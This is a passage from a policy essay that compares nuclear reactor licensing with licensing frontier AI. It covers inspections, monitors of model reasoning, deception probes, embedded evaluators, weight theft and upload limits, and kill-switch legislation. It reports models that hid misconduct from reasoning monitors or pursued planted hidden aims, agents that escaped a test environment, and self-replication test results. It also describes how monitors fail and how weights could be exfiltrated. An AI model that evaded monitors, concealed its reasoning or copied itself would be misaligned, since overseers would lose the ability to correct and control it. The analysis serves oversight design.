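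A third of the example model's original computation is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $230 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour. A company that spent $7 million on fine-tuning would use about 1% of the original computation, far below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

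The threshold is lower for a modifier that can't find out or estimate how much computation the original used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, which would cost less than $5 million. The same $7 million project would therefore make the company a provider if the developer kept its training total secret but not if the developer published it, even though the risk would be the same.

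The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data requires more computation on a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The threshold keeps thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes from being classed as providers, and a licensing authority would want to spare them too. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of well-chosen data can restore an ability that filtering removed. It also counts only training, so someone who builds a much better scaffold would not become a provider.

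A licensing law could also require any company that fine-tunes a licensed model on hacking or biology data, or sells a scaffold for that kind of work, to test the resulting system and report any score above the licence limit. Established companies would probably comply, but a criminal who downloaded the weights would not, and the authority might never learn that the modified model existed.

### Controlling access to a hosted model

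The authority has the most control over a model that stays on its developer's servers. Customers then fine-tune the model on those servers, so the developer can inspect their data and test the result before they use it. The licence should require these checks and make the developer answerable for the fine-tuned version. Making the developer answerable fits the Commission's suggestion that control over the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier.

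Scaffolds are harder to control because they usually run on the customer's own computers. The developer sees the customer's requests but may not see what the customer is building with the answers. To OpenAI and Google, Land's system would have looked like ordinary puzzle questions. The developer can still limit how much computing a customer uses on hacking tasks, verify the identity of anyone who needs more, and look for accounts that work together. These limits matter because a model that fails with a little computing may succeed when given much more.

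If a retest shows that people can now push a hosted model past its limit, the developer can strengthen the filters, remove a tool or restrict access to vetted customers. This licensing function therefore still works for hosted models, but it has to make the developer responsible for what its customers can make the model do. It fails for open-weight models because no licensee can bring the model back within its limits after release.

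## Inspecting a system whose inner workings are hard to read

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict a tool or test a customer's fine-tuned version, but the authority has to check that it does. Nuclear plant inspectors can compare instrument readings with written limits and watch the staff at work. AI inspectors can also watch the staff, but they have no instrument for the model that is as reliable as a pressure gauge.

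### Readings, limits and required actions

Most American power reactors are pressurised-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Detectors outside the reactor vessel measure the core's power by counting neutrons. Other instruments measure the water's pressure and its temperature as it enters and leaves the core. A plant typically has four separate sets of power detectors, and the reactor shuts down automatically if any two of them read about 109% of the licensed power, which is about 3,270 megawatts of heat for the example reactor. Because a shutdown requires two high readings, one faulty detector can't cause or prevent it.

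Every day the operators also calculate the reactor's heat output from the flow and temperature of the water that carries the heat away. If the result differs from the neutron detectors' reading by more than about 2%, they adjust the detectors. The two methods rely on different physics, so they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

The technical specifications set out how staff must respond to an abnormal reading and how quickly. For example, if the cooling system loses more than a gallon of water a minute and nobody knows where it is going, the staff usually have four hours to correct the leak before they must start shutting down the reactor. An inspector can check the reading, the time and the response without judging whether the whole plant is safe.

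### The light at Three Mile Island

Good instruments can still mislead people. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened to reduce pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

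The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. Steam elsewhere in the system had pushed that level up, so they thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Sensors above the core did detect extreme heat, but the plant's computer printed question marks for any temperature above 700°F. Technicians took some readings by hand and got more than 2,000°F, but their supervisors dismissed those readings as faulty.

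The NRC later required plants to install a direct indicator of the valve's position and instruments that would show when the core was poorly cooled. An AI authority should likewise ask whether anyone has checked each measure it uses against the condition that measure is meant to detect.

### Resident inspectors and coloured findings

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the owner has to give them office space and immediate access to the site "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". They can walk into the control room unannounced, read the maintenance records and talk to the staff. The NRC normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

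Since 2000 the NRC has organised this work through its Reactor Oversight Process. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is green, and higher numbers move through white and yellow to red. Inspectors use the same four colours to grade the problems they find, mostly by how much each problem raised the risk of core damage. An added risk below 1 in a million a year is green, and one above 1 in 10,000 is red. Worse colours bring more inspections, and very poor performance can lead to a shutdown.

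The invented plant with two emergency pumps shows how the grading works. A pipe there breaks once in 1,000 years, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts. Suppose an inspector discovers that pump A was out of order for 73 days, a fifth of a year. During that time the core depended on pump B alone, so the frequency of core damage was 1 in 100,000 a year instead of about 6 in 10 million. The added risk was:

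(0.00001 − 0.0000006) / 5 ≈ 1.9 in a million

US nuclear regulators can use a risk calculation to grade an inspection finding, for example as "white", which means low to moderate safety significance. Without a comparable calculation, an AI inspector would have to grade a broken safeguard by judgement, for example by whether it was the only one against a particular kind of attack.

The colours can also fail to show a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Until then the NRC had considered the company a good performer.

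### Fewer inspection hours in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that it expects to cut baseline inspection hours by 38% (NRC, 2026). In the paper proposing the changes, NRC staff called them the most substantial since the process began. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors, but new grading rules will produce fewer green findings.

The NRC dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important requirements into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Since 2025 it had already steered inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each procedure. Under the NRC commissioners' instructions, a 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year. Obadina and Siwy explain in *Problem Identification and Resolution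 (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the team that examines how a plant finds and fixes its own problems will have two members instead of four and cover one area instead of four.

The commissioners also decided that the NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead observe exercises run by plant owners (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Another proposal, from September, would reduce routine reporting and revise the rules on reporting non-emergency events (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

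The NRC justifies the cuts by saying that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. That is reasonable for an industry with decades of operating records, though few findings can also mean that inspections deter bad practice or, as at Davis-Besse, miss it. One commissioner who voted for the changes warned that "the devil will be in the details", according to the NRC's voting record. An AI authority would have no comparable operating record, so it should copy the older, more extensive version of the process and cut it back only once it has evidence to justify the cuts.

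### The nearest AI measures

The reactor limits in the table are typical of large pressurised-water reactors, and some of the AI measures match them only loosely. A measure counts as validated if somebody has compared it with an independent check of the same thing.

| Reactor variable | Typical limit and action | Nearest AI measure | Is the AI measure validated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux | Automatic shutdown at about 109% of licensed power | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Partly; others can repeat the test, but a better scaffold may raise the score |
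| Cooling-system pressure | Above 2,735 pounds per square inch, shut down within an hour | Refusal rate | For the requests tested, but not for new wordings |
| Rise in water temperature across the core | Automatic shutdown above a calculated limit | Monitoring of written reasoning | Partly; it catches some known misconduct, but a model can leave things out |
| Radioactivity in the cooling water, a sign of damaged fuel | Above the limit, correct it within 48 hours or shut down | Internal probes | Only on examples that researchers created or selected |
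| Leakage from an unknown source | Above 1 gallon a minute, correct it within four hours or shut down | Usage logs | Yes, if they cover all use and the model can't alter them |
| Fuel burnup, the energy that the fuel has produced | Replace the fuel before it exceeds the approved limit | Compute records | Mostly; chip counts and electricity use provide a check |
| Leakage from the containment building | If the building fails its test, repair it within an hour or shut down | Security checks | Against the attackers simulated, but not stronger ones |

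Measures of a company's computers and buildings are easier to validate than measures of its model. An inspector who doubts a compute record can check it by counting the chips and reading the electricity meter. Inspectors have no second method, based on different principles, for checking whether a model is disposed to behave well.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another model can monitor this text for signs of misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read its reasoning caught 95% of one kind of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions.

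The same study found that when the team penalised the model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer that trains a model against its own monitor may therefore make the monitor less reliable while the monitor's results appear to improve. A licence should require developers to disclose any such training, and inspectors should check the training records for it.

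Models can also omit their reasons without any such penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about 25% of the time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. An inspector therefore can't assume that a monitor validated on one model will work as well on the next.

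### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. One of their simplest tools is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it works. To detect deception, they train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers, then test it on new ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with a Llama model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they judged it too weak to be a robust defence. If the example model handles 100 million requests a day and 100 of its answers are deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them. It would also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

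In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied "verbalizable representations", internal states that a model can put into words. An inspector would want to know which states these are, because a monitor that reads only the model's text will miss anything that influences the model without appearing there.

Inspectors also need to know how much access it takes to find a hidden problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model requests as a customer would, did not. The result is only suggestive because there were so few teams, and a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. It is still a good reason to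 give inspectors the weights and the training data.

### What an inspector could conclude

An inspector can test a monitor by planting examples of known misconduct among real records, much as reactor staff check their detectors against the daily heat calculation. If the example developer's monitor catches 190 of 200 planted records, the inspector can be fairly confident that it would catch between 91% and 98% of similar ones. The inspector learns little about how well the monitor catches kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

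The inspector could also establish that the weights on the servers match the approved hash, that the model solved 30% of the hacking tasks with a named scaffold, and that the staff investigated every alarm. None of this would show that the model has no harmful aims. The monitor may raise no alarm because the model is behaving well, because it is leaving its reasons out of what it writes, or because it has recognised the test.

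Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that discussion of auditing has got ahead of the science. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the usual alignment tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could show to be false. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to inspecting whether a company did what it promised.

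### Inspecting the company

Much of a reactor inspector's work is checking people and procedures, and this carries over to AI far better than reading instruments does. An AI inspector can check who has access to the weights, whether the developer ran the tests described in its safety case, and whether managers overruled staff who raised concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes audits of companies' safety and security practices.

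An inspector could, for example, check the response times that OpenAI reported for the September escape against the alarm system's records and the network logs, and interview the person on duty. The inspector would not need to know why the model acted as it did.

Davis-Besse also shows how asking about a company's habits can reveal a physical problem. Rust from the corroding lid clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and staff kept changing the filters without finding the cause. An inspector who asked why the filters needed changing so often might have found the hole much sooner. At an AI company, a similar sign might be an alarm that engineers routinely switch off because it sounds too often.

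But a well-run company can train a dangerous model. Inspecting the company shows whether it follows its safeguards, but the authority still has to decide whether those safeguards are enough.

### Embedded evaluators

AI's closest equivalent to a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outside expert stationed at an AI developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

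Anthropic put part of this in place in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

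A separate METR review of Anthropic, which ran for about 11 weeks until late October, shows what an outsider can find with deep access. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the company's public risk report for August "overall understates" how much Anthropic's work was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

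Outsiders can't fully check these findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

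A public authority could settle much of this dispute. Reactor companies also have trade secrets, and the NRC reads their documents in full but withholds the secret parts from the public. An AI authority could do the same and decide for itself which redactions to allow. Its inspectors would also have a legal right of entry, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, along with testing and auditing (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

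Giving inspectors deep access creates a security risk, because a spy might find an evaluator easier to attack than the developer. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that the evaluator METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Inspectors should therefore work on the developer's secured computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, and follow the same security rules as the developer's staff.

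### Peer review and hired auditors

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company to examine another's plants. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, recommends it as a model for AI. He argues that it worked because the industry supplied people who knew what to look for. He also argues that Amodei's embedded evaluators lack the independence they need.

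The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages candour but leaves the public to trust its judgement. Its ratings still matter to companies, partly because the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums. Peer review works better when a regulator backs it. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how the institute then pressed the company's board until senior managers left.

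AI companies would find peer review harder. Two electricity companies in different states rarely compete for customers, so an engineer from one can study the other's control room without much harm to either. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training runs would learn a direct competitor's most valuable secrets. Victor acknowledges that firms won't want to lend their key employees, and suggests hiring enough engineers who care about alignment to staff the reviews instead.

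Illinois will require annual audits under SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. The law is the first in any state to make frontier developers hire independent auditors, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), starting in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

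These audits check whether a company complies with the law, which auditors can do without understanding everything inside a model. But the example developer would release six versions between audits. An annual audit could reveal a skipped test months later, whereas a resident team might notice it before the release.

### Who chooses the inspectors

An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their permission to do its most important work. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

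Public inspectors can come under pressure too. In 2001, when the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse already had an undiscovered hole in it, the NRC let the plant postpone an inspection by several weeks. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's financial loss had strongly influenced the decision. An AI authority should rotate its inspectors, bar them from owning shares in the companies they inspect, and make them wait before taking a job with one.

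Finding enough experts may be the hardest part. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. A typical nuclear plant has only two resident inspectors, but they have standard procedures, trusted instruments and support from specialists in regional offices.

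The authority would need 30 inspectors to embed six at each of five developers, besides the 17 or so people who review releases and retest old models. If each cost $1 million a year, all 47 would cost about as much as the example developer loses by leaving its chips idle for ten days. The industry could easily pay for them through a levy, and the authority could then choose the inspectors itself. Recruiting them would be harder, since many people with the right skills already work for the companies they would have to inspect.

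## Suspending and revoking a licence when weights can be copied

Inspections and retests protect people only if the authority can act on a bad result. When the NRC orders a reactor to shut down, the fuel stays on the secured site. An AI authority can order a developer to stop running a model, but the order applies only to the copies the developer controls.

### How the NRC stops a plant

The NRC can suspend, modify or revoke a licence if the applicant made a material false statement, or if the owner breaks the licence's terms or the agency's rules. *§ 50.100 Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* also lets the agency act on a newly discovered condition that would have justified refusing the licence, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

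*§ 2.202 Orders*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure. The NRC serves an order that states the violations or hazardous conditions, and the owner normally has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. The order can take effect immediately if safety requires it or the violation was wilful. If the owner challenges the immediate effect, NRC staff must show that they have adequate evidence. The official who hears the challenge may not put the order on hold in the meantime, so a plant ordered to shut stays shut until the challenge is decided.

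The Peach Bottom case shows how quickly a regulator can stop a reactor. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. In the order, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC said it "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The NRC applies the same standard when it grants a licence, and the order didn't depend on any equipment failure.

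The commissioners let the plant restart two years later, after the company retrained its operators. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Losing permission to operate was a far larger penalty than the $1.25 million fine.

A reactor owner that loses permission to operate must still guard the fuel. Its duties continue until the NRC formally ends the licence, normally only after the owner has decommissioned the plant, for which the NRC allows up to 60 years. If the NRC revokes a licence, *§ 50.101 Retaking possession of special nuclear material* lets it immediately take back all such material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. For companies licensed to hold this material, *Modification and Revocation of Licenses* lets the NRC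 seize it before the usual legal procedures in cases of extreme importance.

### Counting fuel and counting files

The NRC can take the material back because it knows how much there is and where. The eCFR's *§ 74.19 Recordkeeping* requires licensees to record the location and identity of their special nuclear material, and *§ 74.13 Material status reports* requires reports from anyone who holds a gram or more, including reactor owners. Material that a licensee has received and not used up or sent elsewhere should still be there, and a physical count can check this.

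Counts of nuclear fuel can be badly wrong. In November 2000 the operator of Millstone told the NRC that two used fuel rods from unit 1 were missing (NRC, 2002). Inventories since 1980 had not detected the loss, according to the NRC's records of the case, and the agency proposed a fine of $288,000. But the rods' recorded places were empty, so a careful count could eventually reveal that they were gone.

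A thief who copies a model leaves the original where it was. The example model's one-terabyte file is 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a network link that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes:

8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

After someone copies the weights, the developer's inventory is still correct. The hash in the baseline document confirms that a file is the approved model, but it can't show how many other copies exist. For the same reason, a developer that loses its licence can't prove that no copies remain, even if it deletes every copy it admits to having.

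Access logs and encryption also help, but only partly. Access logs record who opened or copied the weights, provided that every machine holding the weights keeps logs that nobody can alter. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, so an authority that revoked a licence could have the developer destroy the keys as well as the files. But the chips have to work with decrypted weights, so an attacker who controls a running server may still be able to read them.

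The third measure is a limit on outgoing data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for one in *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* (2024), because weights are very large compared with the text a model sends to its users. If the example model's 100 million daily answers average 4,000 bytes each, they total 400 gigabytes a day. A cap of 40 megabits a second would be just enough to carry them on average, and stealing the weights would take more than two days instead of 13 minutes. A thief who had to hide the file in 1% of the normal traffic would need 250 days, and the developer would have released four newer versions by then.

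A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights, though that would reduce the model's quality. The cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the developer has to guard the building as well.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can cut off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the same day it announced the export-control order.

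The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under this law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors, but never so broadly. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about methods of bypassing the models' safeguards. The company called these methods minor and common to other models.

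The order applied to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to ensure compliance. A company that can't tell which users an order covers has to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

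The controls lasted 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic promised to add classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests, give the government access to models before release, and share information about misuse. While Anthropic refined the classifiers, some routine coding requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

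The episode is good evidence that an authority can suspend a hosted model and obtain stronger safeguards in return. It also shows what a licensing law would add, since the owner of Peach Bottom knew the accusation, the evidence and the conditions for restarting, while Anthropic's customers had only the company's account. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the idea of extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The suspension worked only because Anthropic complied and, as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody else had the weights.

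### The AI Kill Switch Act

House bill H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the government an explicit power to suspend models. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

The bill covers a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 an hour per chip, training the example model would cost about $690 million. The start-up that matches it two years later would spend only about $78 million, so its model would fall outside the bill even if it were just as dangerous.

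After a "covered incident", the department could order a proportionate response, from slowing the model to shutting it down. Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators, and officials would verify that it had obeyed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department didn't respond within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

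Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about four times what the example developer loses by leaving its chips idle. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

The emergency power is narrower than the NRC's. The NRC can act on a hazardous condition before an accident, but the department would first have to find that an incident had occurred, so it could not use the power just because a test revealed a dangerous ability.

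The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible, because developers test models partly to provoke misbehaviour and shouldn't have to report each success as an emergency. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a case. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke out of that environment. A company could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The drafters could settle this by ending the exclusion whenever a test affects somebody else's systems.

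Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch.

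### Stolen weights

A shutdown order can't stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model. A server with eight modern AI chips has enough memory to run the example model, and renting one at $2 an hour per chip would cost $384 a day. Training the model took 100,000 chips, so controls designed to find large clusters would almost certainly miss a single server running a stolen copy.

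Most discussion of preventing theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
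| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The ten attackers in the earlier design basis threat correspond roughly to level 3. Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need help from national-security agencies to reach level 5.

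Developers have since adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated states.

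No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole a frontier model's weights, but there have been smaller losses. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because nothing goes missing when a file is copied and a spy has good reason to keep the theft secret.

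### Weights that anyone can download

In 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but couldn't delete the ones people had already saved.

Vetting each recipient isn't enough when there are many. If 1,000 approved researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one leaks them is about 63%. An authority should therefore treat wide distribution to trusted people almost like publication, and have researchers work with the weights on the developer's computers.

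Open-weight models also limit what the authority can achieve by revoking a hosted model's licence. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. If the authority withdraws a leading hosted model because it is too good at hacking, and the average lag applies to that ability, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model about four months later. The 18-day suspension in June lasted about 15% of that time.

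A four-month lag can still be useful, because software companies could fix many of the flaws that the model had found and the developer could improve its safeguards. The estimate is an average across general abilities, and the lag may be longer for skills that depend on rare data. A revocation might lengthen the lag by stopping competitors from distilling the withdrawn model. But an authority can't count on keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation for years by acting against one company.

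### Servers abroad and models that copy themselves

National borders make revocation harder still. The NRC has no authority over foreign reactors, but a reactor abroad can't serve customers in Ohio. A foreign company can download an American open-weight model, run it abroad and sell those customers access over the internet. The kill-switch bill would let officials investigate abroad only as far as applicable law allows.

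The United States has more influence over the chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. These measures can slow the training of a foreign competitor, but they are unlikely to detect someone running a copied model on eight rented chips. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, officials were also considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

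A model might also copy itself without a human thief. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills this would require, such as renting computers, obtaining weights and staying in operation. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. Models could copy weights from poorly protected systems but struggled with identity checks and keeping themselves running. The institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

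These were controlled tests of individual skills, and passing them doesn't show that a model would escape or could survive for long if it did. Still, an authority shouldn't assume that a model can't copy itself after a shutdown order. Caps on outgoing data and checks by people outside the system help protect against both self-copying by a model and theft by a person.

### Security before training, and the decision to release

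Since the authority can't recall a copied model, its most important decisions come before any copying. The developer has to protect the weights from the start of training, because every checkpoint is a full-sized file that somebody could steal. A thief with enough computers could finish the training even from a checkpoint taken at the first hold point. The authority should have its hired attackers test the security before training starts, and refuse permission if they get the weights out.

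A developer's licence should also continue after its permission to run a model is revoked, as a reactor owner's does. The developer would still have to guard the weights, or destroy them under supervision once investigators had finished with them. The law should specify what happens to the weights if the developer goes bankrupt, because creditors may see them as its most valuable asset.

Publishing a model's weights already needs approval as a change. By approving it, the authority gives up the power to suspend, so waiting has some value. For example, the authority could have the developer offer the model as a hosted service for six months first, then use the reported misuse to decide whether to allow publication.

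With these conditions, suspension and revocation survive for hosted models. They fail for stolen or published ones.

### The case for open release

Many researchers and companies think that requiring permission to publish weights would destroy valuable benefits of open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models spread power over how AI behaves, support innovation and scientific research, and let outsiders examine the technology. They also argue that critics should measure how much risk an open model adds beyond that of existing technology, which studies of misuse had often failed to do. That year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet.

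A good deal of AI safety research supports the case for open models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues needed access to a Llama model's internal activity to test their deception probe, and outside researchers can rarely get that from a closed model. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Nobody can switch off a model that users have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June without warning, over a dispute they had no part in.

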